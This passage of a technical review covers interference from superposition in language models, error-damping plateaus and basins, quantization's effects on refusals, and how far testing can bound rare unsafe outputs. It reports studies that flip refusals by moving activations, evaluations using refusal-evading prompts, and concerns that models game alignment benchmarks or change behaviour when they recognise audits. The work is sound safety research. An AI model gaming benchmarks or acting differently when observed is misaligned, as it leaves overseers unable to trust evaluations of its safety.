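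*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* uses the clean task from the start. A network trained on squared error again learned only half of the functions. The network described earlier, trained on the fourth power of the error, computed all 100 about equally well, as did networks trained on every other power above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8. The best design without superposition had a loss about 26 times that of the fourth-power network. That network represents each input with a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets, much like the random connections in Hänni and colleagues' designs.

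Whether small networks learn to compute in superposition therefore depends on how training penalises errors. Language models learn from a different penalty, based on the probability they assign to the correct next token, so neither result transfers to them directly. The 50-neuron network also has only one layer of neurons, and the researchers leave open whether deeper networks would develop correction layers.

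Nobody has a complete list of the circuits in a language model, so researchers look for indirect signs, such as the suppression of small errors.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for this suppression in the smallest version of GPT-2. They ran the model on 10-token pieces of web text, rotated the last token's residual stream vector near the start of the network without changing its length, and let the model finish the calculation. The probabilities for the next token barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they instead started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed as soon as the rotation began.

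Thresholds between "present" and "absent" could explain this. A random rotation of 40° is large in total, but its effect is spread over all the features. In the earlier example, with 100 active features and 10,000 dimensions, it would lower the read of each active feature from 1 to about 0.77 and add an error of about 0.06 to every read. These changes are usually too small to move a read across a threshold of 0.5. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that there may also be trivial explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations unlike those from real text.

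Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that plateaus, which they call stable regions, emerge during training and become more clearly defined with further training and in larger models. Small changes to the activations have little effect on the output within a region but a large effect at its edges.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, examined how these regions depend on depth in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually changed an early activation from the first text into the corresponding one from the second. For some pairs of texts, the output stayed close to the first text's output, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. For other pairs, it changed steadily, with no plateau.

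Where plateaus existed, they became flatter, and the jump between them sharper, with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. This held whether the researchers measured later or made the change earlier. Inside a plateau, an early error does less damage than a late one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if small errors grew steadily with depth. But the measure is relative because it compares the output's distance from each of the two original outputs. An error can therefore shrink on this measure and still grow in absolute size if the two originals move further apart.

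The damping comes mainly from the layers of neurons. Transformers alternate these with attention layers, which move information between tokens. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that holding the neurons' outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed hardly changed them. The neurons were most sensitive to small changes at the jump.

The step functions described earlier also remove small errors but enlarge those that have crossed the boundary. Plateaus are therefore evidence against errors growing steadily on typical inputs, but they don't rule out large errors on a few.

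These experiments also introduce a single error, usually early in the network, whereas interference can arise in every layer. An error in layer 2 of GPT-2 Large has more than 30 layers in which to fade, but an error in one of the last layers has almost none.

### Does the damping depend on features?

If plateaus exist to remove interference, a model should treat feature directions differently from other directions. It has to respond to a real change in a feature but ignore a small disturbance spread over many features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction on six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights.

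They needed directions that were likely to be features, so they compared pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The average difference in activations between these sentences gave a direction for gender. They built 33 of these contrastive directions, for concepts, human languages and programming languages, and combined them into 318 pairs with little overlap. For each pair, they rotated activations at an early layer towards one direction, towards the other and towards mixtures of both. They recorded how large the perturbation had to be to change the activations near the end of the network by a set amount. Each measurement was the median over 30 five-token prompts.

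Suppose a perturbation has to reach size $r_1$ to break the plateau in the first direction alone, and $r_2$ in the second. If a mixture breaks it when its components have sizes $s_1$ and $s_2$, the researchers fit the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{s_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, only the total size of the perturbation matters, once each direction has been scaled by its sensitivity. If $p$ is greater than 2, a perturbation that mixes directions has to be larger than one along a single direction to have the same effect. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large. As $p$ goes to infinity, this factor approaches 1.41, and each direction acts as if it had its own threshold.

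The main results, from the model Gemma-2-9B, were:

| Type of direction | Median $p$ | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| From a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding features | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| From a search for directions with large effects | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Average difference between unrelated activations | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
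| Main directions of variation in the activations | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The first three types are candidate features and the last three are controls. For contrastive directions, the median stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 across the other five models and under many changes to the method.

The difference between $p = 2$ and $p = 2.3$ matters because $p$ affects how many directions a network can favour. With $p = 2$, a single $D \times D$ matrix determines the response, and that matrix can favour at most $D$ independent directions. A network in superposition has more than $D$ features, so it can protect all of them only if $p$ is greater than 2.

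An extra 5% is small, but the true effect may be larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test on a small noise-removing network whose features they knew, and found values of $p$ from 3 to 3.4. When they instead used directions with a similarity of only about 0.8 to the true features, $p$ fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The contrastive directions in language models may be similarly inexact.

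This is the most direct evidence so far that error correction in language models depends on features, but it is not proof. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models acquire in training. Natural activations might also lie on a curved surface within activation space, and later layers might push any stray activation back towards that surface without any mechanism specific to individual features. In preliminary work, the researchers searched for directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

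The experiment also doesn't measure how much interference the model removes. The threshold for breaking a plateau was half the largest response the less responsive direction could produce, so the test shows where plateaus end more than how well they absorb small errors. If a model is most sensitive along feature directions, it is least protected there. Interference from many features that all push the same read upwards has the same effect as a real signal, so this kind of correction would let it through.

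### Basins around natural activations

Another way to study damping is to map which parts of activation space a model compresses, as Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) did in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They traced a circle through a natural activation, passed every point on it through one or more layers, and measured how fast the output moved along the circle. Relative to the rest of the circle, the layers bring neighbouring activations closer together where the output moves slowly and push them apart where it moves quickly.

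Natural activations lay in slow regions, which the researchers call basins. On a circle through two natural activations, a fast region usually separated their basins. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance also lay in a slow region, but two of them generally shared a single basin. Depending on the model, the barrier between two activations was higher for a natural pair than for a synthetic pair in about 94% to 99.6% of comparisons. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a related difference in GPT-2. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, they built activations from sparse autoencoder features and found that these lacked the plateaus of real ones.

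Changes in the length of the activation vector gave further evidence of correction. Natural activations usually become longer as they pass through a layer, while synthetic ones became shorter at many layers. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations into Llama, this difference gradually disappeared over the following layers. They interpret this as the model moving the activations into more natural regions.

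A synthetic activation has no correct original to return to, though. The result suggests that later layers make unusual activations more typical, but typical activations can still be wrong. If interference pushed an activation over a barrier, the same process would draw it towards the centre of the wrong basin. Basins also affect what a model writes. When the researchers pushed activations from English text towards Chinese, the output language generally changed as the activation moved from one basin to the other. They also found separate basins for refusing and complying with requests, so an error that moved an activation between them could lead a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

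Some effects of an error can remain even when a model damps it. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a vector for an unrelated concept to the activations of one of ten sentences in a Llama model. Later layers weakened the disturbance, but when the researchers added the vector in an early layer, the model could still identify the affected sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Weaker disturbances may have no visible effect. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that random noise changed a model's answers only above a certain strength, which differed between models.

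### Rounding and quantization as natural experiments

Computers also introduce small errors by rounding numbers to a limited precision. Many operators round a model's weights further, storing them with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. Like interference, quantized weights add a new error in every layer, and the same input always produces the same error because the weights are fixed.

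Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how these errors spread through Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, each weight stored in 3 bits. Let $R_\ell$ be the squared error entering layer $\ell$, divided by the squared size of the correct activation. They found that

$$R_{\ell+1} \approx G_\ell R_\ell + Q_\ell$$

where $Q_\ell$ is the new error from that layer and $G_\ell$, the gain, is the factor by which the layer changes the error it receives. Small differences in the gain have large effects over many layers. If $Q$ is the same in every layer and the gain is always 0.9, the error after 30 layers is about 10 times $Q$. With a gain of 1 it is 30 times $Q$, and with a gain of 1.1 it is about 164 times $Q$.

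In the smaller models, the gain stayed above 1 through the middle layers, so errors kept growing. In the larger ones, it was mostly near 1 or slightly below, except for high peaks at isolated layers. Beyond the early layers, most of the error at any layer came from previous layers. The larger models also introduced less new error. On a set of standard tests, the smallest model kept 31% of its above-chance performance with 3-bit weights, and the largest kept 88%.

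These gains allow a rough comparison with the theory. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's design, the squared error has a gain of about 1 when idle circuits block noise, and a gain of 5 when they pass it on in the earlier example with 5,000 circuits. The larger Qwen3 models have gains closer to 1 than to 5. The measured gains are far below what worst-case proofs allow. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a bound that multiplies an early error by $1 + K$ at each later layer, where $K$ is the most that the layer can amplify a change in its input. With $K = 1$, the bound permits growth by a factor of about a billion over 30 layers.

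Errors grow faster in at least one type of model, the looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. *LoopQuant* (2026) measured errors in two such models that stored both weights and activations in 4 bits. With conventional quantization methods, errors accumulated over the passes and spiked at regular intervals, at times exceeding the size of the correct activation. The same weights may produce the same errors on each pass. Linsefors and Bushnaq reshuffle their circuits at every layer to avoid this, but a looped model can't do so between passes.

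Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller and usually stay small. *TTrace* (2025) examined them in a 128-layer model, using a 16-bit number format with a precision of a little under 1%. The errors stayed at about that level, so they did not build up much over the layers.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made a similarly small change to a token's input vector in a model with 1.5 billion weights and followed the difference through the network. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones, whereas in the theory it increases steadily.

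In the middle layers, the size of the error was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original change. This doesn't rule out correction by thresholds, which removes small errors completely only where a neuron's response is perfectly flat. The neurons in this model follow a smooth curve with no perfectly flat part, so they respond in proportion to any small enough change. The changes in this experiment were far smaller than a rotation of 40°, so they don't show how the model treats larger errors.

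Jaca and colleagues also found that an error can take some time to affect the output. They had the model write one text from the original input and one from the changed input, always choosing the most probable token. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged. A model can thus damp an error while calculating each token and still produce a different answer.

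### What medians and small samples can hide

The hypothesis concerns rare inputs, but nearly all of these results describe typical ones, and a typical value can be misleading. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of two language models in extremely small steps and divided the change in the final activation by the size of the step. The median ratio was 0 for both models, but the mean was between 260,000 and 8.8 million. Most steps had no effect because rounding removed them, and a few caused sudden jumps.

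The jumps were small. The means are so high because the calculation divides by tiny steps, and the gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens hardly changed on average. The exception was an input that the researchers had adjusted until two tokens were almost tied. When they tested a grid of microscopic changes around that input, about 16% of neighbouring points favoured different tokens. Rounding causes these jumps, so they are not evidence of interference, but a study of interference that reported only medians could miss the same pattern.

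The plateau results could miss rare cases in which errors grow. With a median over 30 prompts, 14 of them could behave in any way at all and the median would still lie within the range of the other 16. A failure that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 has only a 0.3% chance of appearing among 30 prompts. Finlayson and colleagues averaged most of their curves over 20 to 128 samples. Zhou and colleagues calculated the gains from total squared errors, which they note can be dominated by a few very large components of the activations. A gain near 1 could therefore hide faster growth in smaller components.

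The choice of inputs matters as well as their number because, according to the theory, interference is most dangerous when an input activates unusually many features or a combination that was rare in training. None of these studies selected inputs for either property. The plateau experiments used short pieces of ordinary web text, and Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text in some of their tests.

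Perturbation tests also start from an activation that already contains interference from its own features. They measure how much more error the model can tolerate, not how much of the margin the existing interference has used up. On a rare input, interference might have pushed the activation across a boundary before the test begins. Researchers would then find a plateau around the wrong value, and the input would look as robust as any other.

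## Could a leftover internal error become an unsafe output?

An internal error can change whether a model refuses a request, at least when researchers introduce the error on purpose. No known study has traced an unsafe output in ordinary use back to interference. The evidence that interference could cause unsafe outputs is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments in which researchers moved activations, rounded weights or searched for damaging inputs.

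### From compliance to refusal, and back

Finlayson and colleagues found their refusal and compliance basins in the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct. As a refusal direction, they used the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. The activations of the model's reply lay in the compliance basin when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the refusal basin, further along the refusal direction, when it refused to say how to poison someone.

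The researchers then asked about the sky again, but moved the activation of the reply's first token into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer. The activations of the later tokens also tended to fall in the refusal basin, although the researchers had not moved them. A single error can therefore determine a whole reply, but one request is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

This error only made the model too cautious. A dangerous error would have to move the activation from refusal to compliance, and the demonstration did not test that. The maps suggest this is conceivable, because many tokens of a refusal have a second, shallower basin on the compliance side. But it is probably harder than causing a refusal. Refusals are short and similar, so a few tokens are enough to start one. A harmful answer has to be long and correct, so the error would have to prevent the refusal without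 damaging the model's other abilities, and the model could still stop at any later token.

The researchers' push was also strong and precisely aimed along the refusal direction. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096, so a random error typically has a component along that direction of only 1/64 of its length. The error would have to be about 64 times as long as the push to move the activation equally far in that direction. A shorter interference error could have the same effect if many active features happened to overlap with the refusal direction with the same sign, which is the sort of rare combination the hypothesis requires.

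### What noise and quantization do to refusals

Adding noise to a model has had mixed effects on its safety. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites two earlier results. *Noise injection systemically degrades large language model safety guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) found that noise in the activations weakens safety training. *Navigating the safety landscape* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that random changes to the weights leave average safety intact as long as the model stays within a certain distance of the original.

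Kaya studied the errors caused by quantization in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each, rounding every weight to one of sixteen values (4 bits). One test used 562 harmful requests, each followed by the beginning of a compliant reply for the model to continue. The other used 400 prompts written to get around refusals, and the models wrote their replies from the start. An automated judge labelled the replies.

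The effect differed by model. In the test with the compliant opening, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in that test, but in the other test the share of prompts it complied with fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. The size of the effect is uncertain because the judge missed some harmful replies. Based on Kaya's own labels, the increase for Qwen2.5-3B was 19 percentage points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33.

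To find out whether the size or the pattern of the rounding error mattered, Kaya made further copies of the two models that had changed. One copy had the error reversed, so that every weight moved by the same amount in the opposite direction. Six others had random errors of the same size, made either by shuffling the real error or by drawing new numbers from a bell curve. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points:

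| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed rounding error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The reversed error's effect is not clearly different from zero in either model, but it is clearly different from the real error's effect. Individual random errors could also have an effect. For Llama-3.2-3B, their effects ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points and mostly cancelled in the average. Half the real error made this model 5.8 points less compliant, though its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed.

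Interference is also a fixed pattern, so an experiment that averages over many random disturbances could miss its effect. Averaging over models can hide changes too. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the rate at which small models refused safe prompts barely changed across all models with 4-bit weights, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but it rose by 22.4 points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another.

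Clear-cut refusals seem much harder to disturb. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, compressed in steps to about one bit per weight. The model refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every level of compression. Margins could explain the difference. Kaya cites Razan and Shivam, who found that quantization breaks the original model's weakest refusals, and Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, who found that it shrinks decision margins in sixteen models. If interference acts the same way, the requests most at risk are those a model only just refuses.

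Quantization is still a poor substitute for interference. It introduces errors after training, so the model could not adapt to them during training. Rounding the weights also affects every input, while the hypothesis concerns errors that are large on only a few inputs.

Shifted activations are also less closely tied to unsafe replies than the basins suggest. Kaya measured how far each altered copy had moved along the model's refusal direction. The real rounding error moved both models the expected way, towards compliance in Qwen2.5-3B and towards refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. But one of the random errors moved Qwen2.5-3B nearly as far without making it more compliant.

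### Interference and adversarial examples

The strongest evidence that interference can change a network's output comes from adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack when superposition formed. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

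Stevinson and colleagues tested whether removing superposition would stop attacks. They gave a small network as many dimensions as it had classes, so all the class directions could be perpendicular. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another network, they forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest. Attacks that confused the other classes then left the inputs for this class unchanged. With the width fixed, adding classes made the network steadily easier to attack.

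Interference explains less in image classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues gave a ten-class classifier a two-dimensional bottleneck layer, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* describes an experiment in the opposite direction, in which training toy networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. Indirect measurements suggested the same effect in ResNet18, an image classifier. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the reduction to networks abandoning easily manipulated features during this training, which leaves fewer features to store. This weakens the evidence, because less superposition could then be a side effect of robustness and not its cause. However,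 the abandoned features also had more interference than the ones the network kept, as we would expect if interference made them easy to manipulate.

One measurement fits the idea that interference grows with depth as each layer passes it on to the next. In ResNet18, images altered by a strong attack activated 1.1 times as many features as clean images at the first stage measured, and 2.8 times as many at the last. But the attack program searched for image changes that would alter the final output, so we would expect its effects to be largest near the end whatever the mechanism.

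All these attacks rely on searching for damaging inputs, so they don't measure how often ordinary inputs cause failures. None of them tested a language model's refusals.

### When unreliable components outvote reliable ones

A model can also give a wrong answer when part of it has computed the right one. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models close brackets in computer code. Most of the models often failed when the code needed three or four closing brackets, and all four versions of GPT-2 failed every time it needed four.

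The researchers measured which tokens each neuron and each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) made more likely. Most components were right only on a narrow range of inputs and made wrong tokens more likely on others. A few were right on nearly all inputs. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b was almost always correct, while the whole model scored 96%. In the largest GPT-2, strengthening the ten most reliable heads raised accuracy with four brackets from 0% to about 100%.

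In this paper's title, "interference" means that unreliable components outweigh reliable ones when the model adds up their contributions, not that feature directions overlap. The two might be related in places. For instance, one neuron could not promote the token for three closing brackets without also promoting the token for four. But Rai and colleagues did not test whether superposition caused this, and a model that fails on every example of a task does not have a rare failure. Their results do show that an output can depend on a small difference between large opposing contributions, in which case a small amount of interference could change the output.

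### Errors over a long reply

A very low error rate per token can become a noticeable rate per task. If each token has a probability $q$ of a harmful crossing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a task of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n \approx nq \quad \text{when } nq \text{ is small}$$

Suppose one harmful crossing occurs per 10 million tokens, a rate used only for illustration because nobody has measured it. A task of 10,000 tokens would then fail about once in 1,000 runs, and a task of 10 million tokens would fail 63% of the time. If crossings came in groups of five within the same task, as they might when many operations share a bad read, only about one 10,000-token task in 5,000 would fail.

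The effect of a crossing depends partly on how the software chooses tokens. Suppose the two best candidates have scores of 5 and 4, and the software always takes the higher. An error that narrows the gap by 0.8 leaves the choice unchanged, but an error of 1.2 changes the token, and the model then treats the wrong token as part of the text. An error too small to change the current token can still affect later ones, because attention layers use the slightly wrong activations when processing them. Small errors matter more if the software draws tokens at random. Between these two candidates, an error of 0.8 lowers the chance of the better one from 73% to 55%.

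In Kaya's tests with milder rounding, to 8 bits, changes in a reply's wording seldom changed its safety. Running the same model twice gave identical text, because the software always took the most probable token. Rounding the weights to 8 bits barely affected the models' predictions of ordinary text, but it changed the wording of 92%, 65% and 93% of replies in the three models. The judge's verdict changed for only 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, with nearly equal numbers changing in each direction. These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the compliant openings put many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

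A model might also notice that a reply has gone wrong and correct it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pushing activations towards an unrelated concept at every token, for example cooking terms while the model explained how to organise a closet. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right". About half of these restarts improved the answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of replies. Four smaller models recovered in less than 1%. An instruction to watch for going off topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate to 14.8%.

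In this experiment the disturbance continued throughout the reply. An interference error might instead affect one token and then disappear, leaving only the wrong text. McKenzie and colleagues tested something closer to this case by giving the off-topic openings to the same model without any disturbance. It started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, nearly always successfully. These figures may overstate the usual rate, because the openings came from replies in which the disturbed model had also recovered.

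Explicit restarts of this kind would do little to reduce the risk. If the model caught 3.8% of harmful errors, the failure rate in the example would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 1,040. The true effect could be larger, since McKenzie and colleagues did not count silent corrections. It could also be smaller, because a harmful answer to a harmful question is on topic and lacks the mismatch that can prompt the model to stop when its text is off topic. The researchers leave recovery from safety-related disturbances as an open question.

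### Other causes of rare unsafe outputs

A rare unsafe output is not in itself evidence of interference, because at least three other causes can produce one. The software may draw an unlikely token. The model may generalize poorly, meaning that it never learned to handle inputs of a certain type. Or it may have learned the unsafe behaviour in training, for example because its training data contained that behaviour or its training rewarded it. Each cause should leave different signs:

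| Cause | Same prompt again | Similar prompts | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Fails on some attempts only | Fail at similarly low rates | The unsafe token had a low probability |
| Interference | Repeats the same internal error | Often work once unrelated details change | Other active features pushed a read across its threshold |
| Poor generalization | Repeats the same internal error | Fail if they share the unfamiliar property | The model computed the feature itself wrongly |
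| Learned misbehaviour | Repeats the same tendency | Fail wherever the learned conditions hold | Connections that training strengthened lead to the unsafe output |

Poor generalization is the hardest alternative to rule out, because it also occurs on inputs that were rare in training. For example, Rai and colleagues found components that work only on a narrow range of inputs. Learned behaviour is easier to recognise if it is common. In Ferrara's tests, an independent judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of the Qwen model's open-ended answers at both 4 bits and one bit. A tendency that changes so little when the internal errors change is more likely to come from training than from those errors.

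Causes can also combine. A model that generalizes poorly may recognise an unusual dangerous request only weakly, which leaves a small margin for error. Interference could then use up that margin, and whether the user sees an unsafe output could depend on sampling.

### An experiment to identify the cause

Suppose a model should refuse when its read of the feature "dangerous request" exceeds 0.5. On one dangerous prompt the read is only 0.4, and the model complies. As before, the read is the sum of the feature's own value and the interference. If the feature's own value is 1 and the interference is −0.6, interference caused the failure. If the value is 0.4 and the interference is 0, the model failed to recognise the danger. Adding 0.6 to the read would restore the refusal in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that a push in the refusal direction repairs the output. The experiment has to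 calculate the interference separately, from the other active features and their overlaps, before testing whether it explains the failure. It could proceed as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure with the most probable token at every step, to rule out sampling.
2. Find a similar prompt that the model refuses, and exchange activations between the two runs to locate the decision that differs.
3. Calculate the interference in that decision without using the model's output.
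4. Subtract the calculated interference and check whether the model refuses.
5. Add the same interference to the prompt that the model refused and check whether it complies.

The controls that Kaya used for rounding errors would suit this experiment. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) applies similar controls to a preference for pandas that models picked up in training. In the example, removing half of the interference should raise the read to 0.7, and doubling it should lower the read to −0.2. A random change of length 0.6 in 10,000 dimensions would typically move the read by only 0.006, so it should almost never restore the refusal. Researchers could also remove the interference from one layer at a time. If no single layer contributed enough to cross the margin but several together did, the failure would also support the growth link.

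Step 3 is the main obstacle. Kaya could calculate the rounding error exactly by subtracting the original weights from the rounded ones, but no interference-free copy of a language model exists to subtract. Olah and colleagues discuss defining the unwanted part of a connection between features either by comparing the connection with its ideal strength in a model without superposition, or by removing the connection and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Neither method is practical for a whole model, since 10 million features have about 100 trillion possible connections between them. The researchers think testing a small number of connections should be feasible, which might be enough to examine one failure. Keeping only the strong connections would not separate the useful ones from the unwanted ones, because the two overlap in strength.

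A small model trained on artificial text would avoid this obstacle, because researchers could choose its features in advance. They could train some copies with the safety features held perpendicular to all others, as Stevinson and colleagues did with one class. In other copies, they could hold the same number of unrelated features perpendicular instead. If interference causes rare unsafe outputs, the copies with protected safety features should produce fewer unsafe outputs on unusual combinations of features, even if both groups perform equally well on common ones.

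## How tightly can ordinary testing bound a rare failure rate?

A developer can test for rare unsafe outputs without knowing their cause, by running a model on many inputs and counting the failures. If there are none, the failure rate is probably low, but how low depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble real use. A few tens of thousands of tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Much lower rates still matter for a service with a billion queries a day, and ruling those out takes far more tests.

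### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a randomly chosen query with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. An unreliable model can pass by luck, so the tester looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean result would be surprising. By convention, that is where its probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

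If $n$ independent tests show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate is higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures is less than 5%. The 99% bound is about $4.6/n$, and a single failure raises the 95% bound to about $4.7/n$.

| Clean tests | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion queries |
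|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Running 30 million queries is feasible, since a service of this size handles that many in 43 minutes. Checking the replies is harder. If an automated judge misses half of all unsafe replies, the bound doubles. If it also flags one safe reply in 10,000, people have to review 3,000 false alarms before they can say the test found no unsafe replies.

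### What counts as an independent test?

The rule assumes that each test is a separate random draw from the queries the model will receive in use. Running one prompt many times doesn't meet this condition, because the prompt causes the same interference every time.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random and collects 1,000 replies to each, all of them safe. For failures caused by interference from the prompts themselves, the bound is 3 in 1,000, because the tester tried only 1,000 prompts. Repeating a prompt only explores the randomness of sampling, so the million safe replies don't lower this bound to 3 in a million.

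Repeating a prompt does give some information about interference later in a reply, since two long replies to the same prompt can activate different features towards the end. But the interference while the model processes the prompt is the same each time, and it may determine whether the model refuses.

Prompts built from templates cause a similar problem. A tester might write 300 requests and make 100 versions of each by changing names and places. If a failure depends on features that all versions of a request share, the 30,000 prompts count as only about 300 tests, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. If the failure depends on unrelated details, each version is closer to a new test. The tester doesn't know which is true, so it is safer to vary the topic, language and length as well as the names.

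Tests that influenced a model's training are not independent evidence either. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether AI companies' training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. If it has, a clean result on those benchmarks is weak evidence about the failure rate on other inputs.

### Inputs that tests rarely reach

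A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in a small group of inputs. Suppose an uncommon group, such as requests that mix two specialised subjects, makes up 1 in 10,000 queries. In 100,000 random tests, it appears about 10 times. If all the tests are clean, the 95% bound on the group's own failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

or 26%. (The approximation $3/n$ gives 30%, because it is accurate only for larger samples.) The overall bound is still 0.003%. The two figures are consistent, because a group that fails 26% of the time but makes up only 1 in 10,000 queries adds just 0.0026% to the overall rate.

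If the group's share of use rises after release, the overall rate rises with it, although the model hasn't changed:

| Group's share of use | Overall failure rate if the group fails 26% of the time | Failures per day with a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0026% | 26,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.026% | 260,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.26% | 2.6 million |

In the last row, the failure rate is more than 80 times the bound that the tests seemed to establish. Such a shift in inputs could happen when a new profession starts using the model, or when a company builds it into a product that sends it unusually long documents. For interference, the most worrying shift would be towards inputs that activate more features.

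If testers know which group is at risk, they can test it directly, and 30,000 tests without a failure would bound its failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would need about 300 million tests to include that many from the group. But nobody knows in advance which combinations of features interfere badly, and there are too many to try them all. With a million features, 100 of them active on each input, covering every pair once would take at least 100 million inputs, and covering every set of three would take at least a trillion. Most of these combinations never occur in use, but a tester can't easily tell which ones will.

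The same difficulty exists in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

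Language models complicate testing because they can recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic measures this in its automated audits by having a judge score readouts of the model's internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the judge found Claude Mythos 5.2 treating the situation as a test, and letting this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes as a result.

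A model's awareness of a test could affect interference even if the model has no tendency to behave better when observed. If the model has a feature for "this is a test", that feature is active during the audit and adds interference to every read. In real use, that feature is inactive and other features are active instead. The effect might be tiny, but it is another way a test can differ from the use it is supposed to represent.

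### Lessons from safety-critical software

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Their work on software testing applies to interference better than the theory of noisy circuits does, because a software bug, like interference, has the same effect whenever the input and state are the same.

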